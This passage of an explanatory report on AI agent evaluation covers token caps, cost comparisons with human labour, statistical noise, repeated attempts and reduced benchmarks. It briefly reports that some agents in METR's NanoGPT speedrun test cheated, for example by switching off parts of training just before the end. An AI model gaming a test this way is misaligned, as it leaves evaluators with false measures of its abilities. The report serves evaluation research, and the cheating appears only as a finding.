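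If the ratio stays at 3% while the tasks become ten times as long, repeating the test at the new horizon a year later will cost about $365,000, ten times as much as before. If Ord is right and the hourly cost also doubles, it will cost about $730,000. The actual cost could be higher in either case, because the 3% comes from successful attempts and an evaluator also pays for failed ones.

### Comparing agents and people by what they spend

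For some tasks, testers can avoid timing people from start to finish. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value than the person only below that budget. The measure suits tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program faster.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors told METR how much work an improvement takes, and a language model estimated the effort behind recent entries. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

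METR then ran six separate attempts by agents to beat a record from March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their programs. Some agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

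The human side of this comparison was very cheap, since two interviews replaced hundreds or thousands of hours of paid attempts, but it was imprecise. If a 1% gain really costs $5,000 of human labour, an agent that levels off at 1% has an expenditure horizon of $5,000 instead of $2,500. METR points out that such errors should have less effect on comparisons between agents, because they shift all the horizons in the same direction.

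Running the agents was expensive, and tokens were only a small part of the cost. In most attempts, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of spending because the agents had continuous access to four servers with H100 GPUs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient and that a better one could cut the cost considerably. A budget for a similar test should limit machine time as well as tokens, and set aside money for retesting the results.

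The measure will also stop working if agents become better value than people at every budget, because the two curves will no longer cross. METR suggests that testers could then compare the cost of reaching the same score with people and with agents. Testers would still have to estimate the human cost, but they would only have to fund the agent until it reached the chosen score.

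## Choosing a token budget for each attempt

If an agent fails a task with a budget of 10 million tokens, it may be unable to do the task or it may have needed 12 million, but the benchmark records a zero in both cases.

Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The tester knows that success would have taken more than 10 million tokens, but not how many more, or whether the agent would have succeeded at all. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, study how to predict the number of steps an agent needs when the tester stops some attempts early. They point out that the predictions become too cautious if the tester assumes every stopped attempt would have exceeded the predicted number of steps, and too optimistic if the tester ignores errors hidden by the early stop.

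Suppose a benchmark caps each attempt at 10 million tokens, and 20 of 100 attempts succeed while the cap stops the other 80. A score of 20% correctly gives the share of attempts that succeed within the cap, but it may greatly understate what the agent can do. Leaving out the 80 stopped attempts would give a misleading score of 100%. Reporting the score at several budgets avoids both mistakes.

### Drawing the curve from one set of attempts

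A tester doesn't need to run the benchmark again for each budget. It is enough to make every attempt once with a high cap and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. Then, for any lower budget *b*:

> score at *b* = attempts that succeeded within *b* tokens ÷ all attempts

McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves this way. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares agents on offensive and defensive security tasks, also considers budget comparisons most credible when the tester applies the lower limit afterwards to the same completed attempts. If each budget had its own set of attempts, some of the difference in scores would be due to luck.

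The table shows an invented example with 100 attempts, a cap of 40 million tokens and a price of $0.60 per million. Agents stop when they succeed, and failed attempts use the whole budget.

| Budget per attempt | Successes | Total tokens | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 | 492 million | $295 | $37 | |
| 10 million | 20 | 922 million | $553 | $28 | $22 |
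| 20 million | 30 | 1,672 million | $1,003 | $33 | $45 |
| 40 million | 38 | 2,992 million | $1,795 | $47 | $99 |

It helps to plot the curve with tokens on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling takes up the same width. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which makes the curve nearly straight on this scale.

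A curve drawn from one long attempt may understate how well an agent would do on a smaller budget. METR notes that one long attempt is equivalent to separate attempts at each budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much it expects to be able to spend. An agent that knows it has 40 million tokens may spend the first 10 million exploring, while an agent with only 10 million would have submitted an answer by then. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much the expected budget affects their behaviour. Testers could get some idea of this by running a few separate attempts at the smaller budget.

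The curve also can't fall, because a correct answer still counts if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, even when the model had no way of knowing which one was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, solve rates were lower on most benchmarks. Scoring the agent's final answer better reflects what an ordinary user would get.

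The tester also has to decide which tokens the cap counts. The 100-step agent in the earlier cost example sent 10.1 million input tokens but wrote only 50,000 output tokens. A cap of 10 million total tokens would stop it at about the same point as a cap of 50,000 output tokens.

### Checking whether the score is still rising

If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

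> growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 point as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this rule means a curve has levelled off if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. In the invented example, the last doubling added 8 points, or about 27 points per tenfold increase, so the score was still rising quickly.

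On small benchmarks, the rule is very sensitive to single successes. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each of 12 FrontierMath problems, which gives 60 attempts per curve. One success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase, so a curve counts as flat only if it has no late successes. Even with 500 attempts, two late successes put a curve above the threshold. The team uses the rule only as a descriptive convention, and a tester shouldn't base an expensive decision on it alone.

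Checking why attempts ended also helps. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback on answers, 34% of attempts on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. A higher cap might help the TerminalBench attempts that ran out of tokens, but it would do little when a model keeps repeating its answer.

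Some agents stop too early. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PostTrainBench, which allows agents 10 hours to train a model. Several agents stopped after an average of two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. In such cases the tester needs to change the scaffold so that it prompts the agent to continue. After every submission, McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach.

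Judging a plateau by eye can go wrong too. joelbkr of METR recalls that staff there expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off as agents made more attempts. The curve seemed to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data it kept rising in a straight line. That curve showed the best result from several separate attempts, whereas the score within a single attempt typically does level off.

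### What larger budgets added

A June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues tested how much evaluations miss at the usual token budgets. The team ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same scaffold on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The benchmarks were TerminalBench, FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro (software repair), HealthBench (answers to medical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields).

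Each model made five attempts at every task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the scaffold reported only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, or gave a partial score on HealthBench, and ended the attempt once the answer was fully correct. In both conditions, the model could submit up to 999 answers, but the scaffold stopped it if three or more in a row were equivalent.

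The table compares the usual published budgets with the study's caps. The gains are averages across models and both conditions. The last column shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the budget increase, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
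| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little, mainly because the cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget. All six models were still improving at that cap, according to the plateau rule. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even with a budget 625 times as large.

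This also helps explain why AISI reported a much larger gain in its July article on the same research, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The table starts from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, the top of the range of usual budgets for each benchmark. Those ranges start at 0.9 million and 0.5 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated them from published limits on time and number of steps. Most of the gain on software tasks therefore comes before the table's starting points. A tester whose cap is 1 million tokens has much more to gain from raising it than one whose cap is already 10 million. AISI doesn't say whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the original score. A score of 40% would rise to 65% on the first reading and 50% on the second.

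The 12-point gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are also uncertain. They are averages across models, with margins of ±11.0 and ±10.4 points in the study. A single FrontierMath problem is worth more than 8 points, and the newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because users rarely have a grader who knows the answer. Feedback is more realistic in programming, where the agent can often run tests.

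The study also reused results from two sets of cybersecurity tests. All ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at the end of the tested range, which went up to 100 million tokens. The oldest and newest models had levelled off, probably because the oldest had reached the limit of its ability and the newest had already completed most of the steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) had reported no plateau among seven models, all released by the end of February 2026.

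Extra spending improves results on only some security tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, models solved more of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, when they had larger budgets. But on BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score and spent less than some models that did worse. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

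### Why newer models need a higher cap

McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between model generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts. *Reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty, with the efficiency results converted from logarithms:

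| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

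The team concludes that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They solved harder tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five, but used tokens more efficiently on only four. Some of the token savings were still large, such as the 75% reduction on capture-the-flag tasks. A tester who lowered the cap because a new model solves the old tasks with fewer tokens could miss the harder tasks that only the new model can solve.

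Evaluators can also split the same total token budget among several shorter attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the tokens for one long attempt among ten short ones, the chance that at least one was correct rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and the three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. The method also assumes that someone can identify the correct attempt. For long agent tasks, it is safer to give each attempt enough tokens before adding more attempts.

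### The cost of measuring a curve

The study's design shows how expensive a full set of curves could be. If every attempt used its whole budget, one attempt at each task in the five main benchmarks would need:

> (86 × 10) + (100 × 30) + (12 × 10) + (100 × 10) + (100 × 5) = 5,480 million tokens

Running six models under two conditions, with five attempts each, multiplies this by 60, to 328.8 billion tokens. That would cost about $197,000 at $0.60 per million. The price per token would be higher for tasks without tools, because output makes up more of the total.

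SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 180 billion of those tokens, or $108,000, although raising its budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. FrontierMath accounts for 7.2 billion, or about $4,300, and gained nearly 12 points. The tester could have found much of this difference by running a pilot before choosing the caps.

Actual token use must have been well below the cap. With feedback, attempts ended as soon as the model succeeded, and almost no HealthBench attempts ran out of tokens. In AISI's March tests with a cap of 50 million tokens, attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The budget still has to cover many attempts, and AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

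A cheaper approach is to continue only a random sample of the unfinished attempts. To correct for missing observations, Lotan and colleagues weight each observed error by one divided by the chance that the tester would observe it. The same weighting can estimate a benchmark score at a higher cap.

In the invented example, 20 of the 100 attempts succeed within 10 million tokens and 80 remain unfinished. The tester picks 20 of those 80 at random and continues them to 40 million. Each continued attempt represents four unfinished ones, because one in four was picked. If 5 of the 20 succeed, the estimated number of successes at 40 million tokens is 20 + (5 × 4) = 40, a score of 40%.

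Continuing only a random sample of the attempts takes about 1.4 billion tokens instead of 3 billion, but the sampling adds a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The sample must be random because continuing only the most promising attempts would make the estimate too high. The scaffold also has to save each agent's history and environment so that the attempt can resume.

### Estimating expensive performance from cheaper runs

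Some budgets are too large for any tester to try. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), slides for a Stanford course, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that safety tests typically spend less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million running a model. He proposes reporting scores against computation or time and using them to project what a model could do with more of either. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, he also calls for changing benchmarks and companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

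Like Cottier, Brown argues for testing capabilities while they are still expensive, and suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. A 10,000-fold drop in one year is far faster than any rate Gundlach and colleagues or Roodman and Bye measured. At Roodman and Bye's average rate, a drop that large would take more than three and a half years.

Making the projection is harder. The simplest method is to extend the straight line on the logarithmic scale. In the invented example, the score rose by 12 points between 5 million and 10 million tokens. Extending that line by two doublings predicts a score of 44% at 40 million, but the actual score was 38%. A tester can check this method on any completed curve by setting aside the high-budget results and predicting them from the rest.

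Projections over longer distances are much less reliable. If the score kept rising by 8 points per doubling from 38%, it would reach 100% at about $5,000 per attempt, one two-thousandth of the $10 million in Brown's example. A score can't exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink, and the results from cheap attempts don't show at what budget that happens.

Statisticians have better methods for predicting the results of many separate attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, start from the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts:

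> chance of success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. The number of tasks solved in repeated attempts depends on how *p* varies across the benchmark, as well as on its average. If every task has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts will solve about 65% of them. If the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, the average is still 10%, but ten attempts solve no more tasks than one.

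Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how *p* varies across tasks. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes and attempts on each task. They then use it to calculate the average chance of success in *k* attempts. They also make more attempts at the hardest tasks, because those largely determine the results for large *k*.

They checked their predictions against 10,000 attempts at each problem and found them more accurate than those from the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. That method treats the points it fits as independent, although they all come from the same attempts. It also assumes a power law that may apply only when the number of attempts is large.

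The improved method suits questions such as how often someone who keeps trying will get past a model's safeguards. It doesn't suit a single long agent attempt, because it assumes that every attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success, whereas an agent can read an error message and correct its code. The method also assumes that every task has some chance of success, so it can overestimate the results of very many attempts if the model can't do some of the tasks.

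All these methods can miss sudden gains. The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, took at least 30 million tokens to complete, so a curve of completions measured up to 10 million tokens would be flat at zero. A tester who extended that curve would conclude that more tokens don't help. Partial scores make this mistake less likely, because a rise in the number of steps completed could show progress long before any model finishes the attack.

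Time is another limit. Brown says in his slides that the only way to know for sure what a model will do after working for a month is to run it for a month. More computers can run many attempts at once, but they can't compress a month of one agent's work into a day. AISI is developing methods to forecast performance at high budgets, but still lists their feasibility as an open question.

### Setting and reporting the cap

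The right cap depends on the purpose of the evaluation. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which in the invented example is 10 million tokens, at $28 each. That budget is reasonable for someone who wants to complete tasks cheaply, but a poor choice for safety testing, because it would miss 18 of the 38 successes.

A buyer can do better by comparing the cost of each extra success with its value, an approach similar to the expenditure-adjusted score METR describes. If each completed task is worth $60, it makes sense to raise the cap from 10 million to 20 million tokens, where the extra successes cost $45 each, but not from 20 million to 40 million, where they cost $99 each.

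Someone testing the limits of a model's ability should keep raising the cap until the score levels off. joelbkr also accepts a cap equal to the cost of human labour for testers who care about cost. For a 20-hour task at $150 an hour, that cap would be $3,000, which buys about 5 billion tokens at $0.60 per million. Most testers will run out of money before they reach it. Where it applies, METR's expenditure horizon gives a lower cap, since it marks the budget above which people are better value than the model.

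A low token cap can still help compare models that would otherwise all score close to 100%, but it stops distinguishing them once they improve enough. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow cyber tasks, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

A tester can set a cap as follows:

1. Run a pilot with the newest model on easy and hard tasks. Start with a cap several times the usual one, and tell the agent its budget.
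2. Record the tokens used at each success and the reason each failed attempt ended.
3. Draw the curve and calculate the growth over the last doubling. If the score levelled off well below the cap, lower the cap but leave some margin for harder tasks.
4. If the score is still rising, raise the cap. If that costs too much, continue a random sample of the unfinished attempts.
5. Fix the cap before the full evaluation and use it for every model in the comparison. Older models may need new attempts if their original cap was lower.

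Published evaluations often leave out the information a reader needs to interpret the cap. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. They found that 69% didn't report a token limit, 77% didn't report a time limit and 56% didn't report the number of attempts per task. Some of the evaluations with no reported limit may not have had one, but a reader can't tell.

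A report should state the cap, which tokens it counts and any limits on time or steps. It should also give the number of answers the agent could submit, the feedback it received and whether it was told its budget. For the invented example, the result could read: "38% of attempts succeeded within 40 million total tokens. The other 62% reached the cap, and the last doubling of the budget raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, so 38% is a lower bound."

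## Choosing how many tasks to run and how often

Once a tester has set the cap and knows roughly what an attempt costs, they still have to decide how to spread the attempts across tasks. A budget of 400 attempts covers 400 tasks once each or 50 tasks eight times each, and the better plan depends on what the tester wants to know.

### Two sources of noise

A score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's authors happened to choose, since another 50 tasks of the same kind might have suited the model better. It also depends on luck in each attempt, because an agent can fail a task that it solved an hour earlier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two combine:

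> variance of the score = (V_tasks + V_luck ÷ K) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of attempts at each. V_tasks measures how much the model's true success rate varies from task to task, and V_luck is the variance of one attempt's result on a given task, averaged over all tasks. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

With one pass-or-fail attempt per task, V_tasks and V_luck add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall success rate. A single run of 50 tasks with a 50% success rate therefore has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or 7.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 64%.

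Repeating tasks reduces only the variance due to luck. In an example from Miller, the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_luck 1/6. Two attempts at each task cut the total variance by a third and four attempts halve it, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the luck directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) The highest and lowest scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. One agent, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By Miller's formula, luck accounts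 for about half the variance in that agent's score on a single run.

Runs still differed at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make them identical. In one case, two attempts by the same model matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". This led to different commands, and only one attempt fixed the bug. A temperature of zero can also change what the tester is measuring. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the other scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

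Two common mistakes make a score look more precise than it is. The first is to treat repeated attempts at a task as separate tasks. If a tester counts eight attempts at each of 50 tasks as 400 tasks, the standard error comes out at 2.5 points, but in Miller's example the correct figure is 4.6. Averaging the attempts at each task and calculating the standard error from the 50 averages fixes this. The second mistake is to treat related tasks as independent. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. SWE-bench Verified may need the same correction because its 500 tasks come from only 12 code repositories.

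### When to buy repeats instead of tasks

The table shows standard errors in percentage points, assuming the even spread of success rates from Miller's example. The setups in the last two rows cost the same to run.

| Plan for each model | Score of one model | Gap between two fairly similar models | Gap between two very similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| 50 tasks, eight times each | 4.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
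| 400 tasks, once each | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

For the score of one model, new tasks are the better buy as long as they cost no more than repeats, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Often, though, the benchmark has no more tasks and someone would have to write them. The number of repeats that gives the smallest variance for a fixed total cost is then:

> best K = √((cost of a new task ÷ cost of an attempt) × (V_luck ÷ V_tasks))

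Timing two people on a new 32-hour task costs $9,600 at $150 an hour. An agent's attempt costs $144 if it costs 3% as much as one person's. If V_luck is twice V_tasks, the best number of attempts per task is about 12. That number falls to about 3 if 20 models share the cost of writing the tasks. METR runs six attempts per task, which is between these two numbers.

Repeating each task also makes sense for a tester who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, for instance to find out whether a published score was a lucky run. V_tasks then drops out of the formula, and the standard error for 50 tasks run eight times each falls from 4.6 points to 2.0. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to a driving test with public questions, where the candidate only has to know those questions. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader skill, so the choice of tasks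 still adds uncertainty to the score.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models take the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so part of the noise cancels out. To benefit from this, the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error of those differences. With *K* attempts by each model:

> variance of the gap = (V_gap + V_luck of model A ÷ K + V_luck of model B ÷ K) ÷ n

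V_gap measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from task to task. It is small when the same tasks are hard for both models. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the success rates of the fairly similar models and 0.9 for the very similar ones. For the very similar pair, nearly all the noise comes from luck in individual runs, so running 50 tasks eight times each is almost as good as running 400 different tasks once.

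Real comparisons tend to favour repeats in this way. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that luck usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by at least about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing or repeats. Either method alone reduced that threshold to 8 points, and both together to between 2 and 4.

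Wang also gives a rule of thumb for judging published single-run results. The standard error of a paired gap is usually about the same as that of one model's score. Near a 50% success rate, a gap is therefore evidence that one model is better only if it is at least 14 points on a 50-task benchmark, or 4.4 points on a 500-task one.

Smaller gaps are expensive to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of finding a real gap on SWE-bench Verified. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gap takes 36. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices of $715 for one run with a Claude 5 model and $760 with GPT-5.5. At those prices, comparing the two would cost about $13,300 for a 2-point gap and $53,100 for a 1-point gap. The result would apply only to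 the benchmark's 500 tasks, because the calculation doesn't account for how scores would vary with a different choice of tasks.

Miller recommends that new benchmarks include at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. That figure is a mistake, and with the example's assumed correlation of 0.5 it should be about 730. The example also assumes that luck plays no part, as if the tester knew the model's exact chance of success on each question. With one attempt per question and as much luck as in the earlier example, the number needed rises to about 3,600, far more than any agent benchmark described here contains.

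### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Two other measures tell them apart. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has made *m* attempts at a task and *c* succeeded, the estimates for that task are:

> pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)
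>
> pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose 6 of 10 attempts at a task succeed. Any five attempts must include a success, because only four failed, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 6 of the 252 sets of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is 2.4%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all its tasks.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the average success rate was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If the agent had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. The real figures are closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

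Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a correct answer and discard the others, such as a programmer with a good set of tests or an attacker who needs to break into a system only once. A safety evaluator should therefore look at pass@k when asking what a model could help someone do. Pass^k suits work where nobody checks the results, such as a customer-service agent that has to apply the refund policy correctly every time. Hugging Face reports that on one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight of its attempts.

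Measuring either quantity takes at least *k* attempts at every task, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Eight attempts per task would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of evaluating one agent on PaperBench from $9,680 to about $77,000.

Running every task eight times is poor value if the only goal is a more precise average. In Miller's example, four attempts per task reduce the standard error by 29% and eight reduce it by 35%, so going from four to eight would add $160,000 to the leaderboard's bill for little extra precision. A cheaper way to measure consistency is to run every task once and then run a random quarter of them seven more times. This would reduce the leaderboard's cost to about $110,000, but on a 50-task benchmark the measure of consistency would rest on only about a dozen tasks.

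### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each GAIA and τ-bench (airline customer service) task five times. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. They also reworded each task's instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

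They used these tests to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same result and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. An agent that fails every attempt also gets a perfect score, so outcome consistency means little without the success rate.

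Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had solved in another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. The models' stated confidence came to match their success rates more closely, but on GAIA it was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

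The finding comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and 26 tasks are too few to show small improvements. The overall score is an unweighted average of three very different qualities, and another weighting could give a different trend. The low consistency is harder to dismiss because every model showed it on both benchmarks.

The tests were also expensive. Each model needed 12 passes through a benchmark: five repeats, five rewordings, and one pass each for the faulty tools and the changed formats. At the median cost of $140 for a GAIA run, that is about $1,700 per model.

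### How question benchmarks shrink

Running fewer tasks frees money for repeat runs, and the savings are very large on question-and-answer benchmarks. Flash-HELM, a cheaper procedure for the HELM benchmark, gives every model a small test and saves the detailed tests for the models near the top. It cut computation 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same ranking, which would reduce the original bill of roughly $100,000 to between $500 and $1,000. tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 questions would have a standard error of up to 5 points.

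tinyBenchmarks relies on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty *b*, and

> chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Statisticians estimate each model's ability (θ) and each question's difficulty (*b*) together, using the results of models that have already taken the whole test. The information one answer gives about a model's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is that model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.01 at 99%. One question that the model has an even chance of getting right therefore gives about as much information as 25 questions that it has a 99% chance of getting right.

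### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Ndzomga applied the same idea to agents by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents had solved. Across seven benchmarks this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a run 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if the remaining tasks cost as much on average as the full set. Hugging Face reports a 2- to 3.5-fold saving. Rankings on the reduced benchmarks correlated with the full rankings at 0.94 on average and 0.87 at worst. Random subsets of the same size often preserved the rankings well too, but an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54.

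The saving is small mainly because agent benchmarks have few tasks. Precision depends on how many tasks remain, not on the fraction removed. MMLU can lose 99% of its questions and still have 100, but GAIA has only 165 tasks in total. Ndzomga's filter left between 15 and 95 tasks per benchmark, leaving little room to cut further. Each remaining task also costs as much as before, because the agent still has to work through all of it.

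Agent tasks are also worse at predicting one another. On Online Mind2Web, the average correlation between results on two tasks was only 0.03, so success on one task barely helps predict success on another. A new scaffold can change which tasks are hard. The filter also needs full-benchmark results from 5 to 15 earlier agents, and those runs cost money.

The filter failed on SciCode, where only 4 of the 65 tasks fell within the 30% to 70% band.

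### What a correct ranking can hide

The filter can keep agents in the right order and still give badly wrong scores. Suppose that past agents always solved 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, sometimes solved 40 and never solved the other 30. The filter keeps only the middle 40:

| Agent | Easy tasks solved | Middle tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Full score | Score on the middle tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
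| A | 30 | 16 | 0 | 46% | 40% |
| B | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54% | 60% |
| C | 30 | 36 | 0 | 66% | 90% |
| D | 30 | 36 | 20 | 86% | 90% |

The reduced test ranks A, B and C correctly but widens the 8-point gap between A and B to 20 points. It also scores D no higher than C, although D solved 20 tasks that no earlier agent had solved.

Someone testing for dangerous capabilities is looking for agents like D. If no past agent could carry out a particular cyberattack, the filter removes that task, and the first model able to do it gets no credit. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after any large jump in performance, which evaluators of frontier models should expect often.

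Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, kept only the 20% of tasks with past success rates closest to 50%, a stricter cut than Ndzomga's, and compared the raw scores with those on the full benchmark. The median error was 12.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 31.1 points on CORE-Bench Hard. Random subsets of the same size had errors of 3.3 and 9.3 points.

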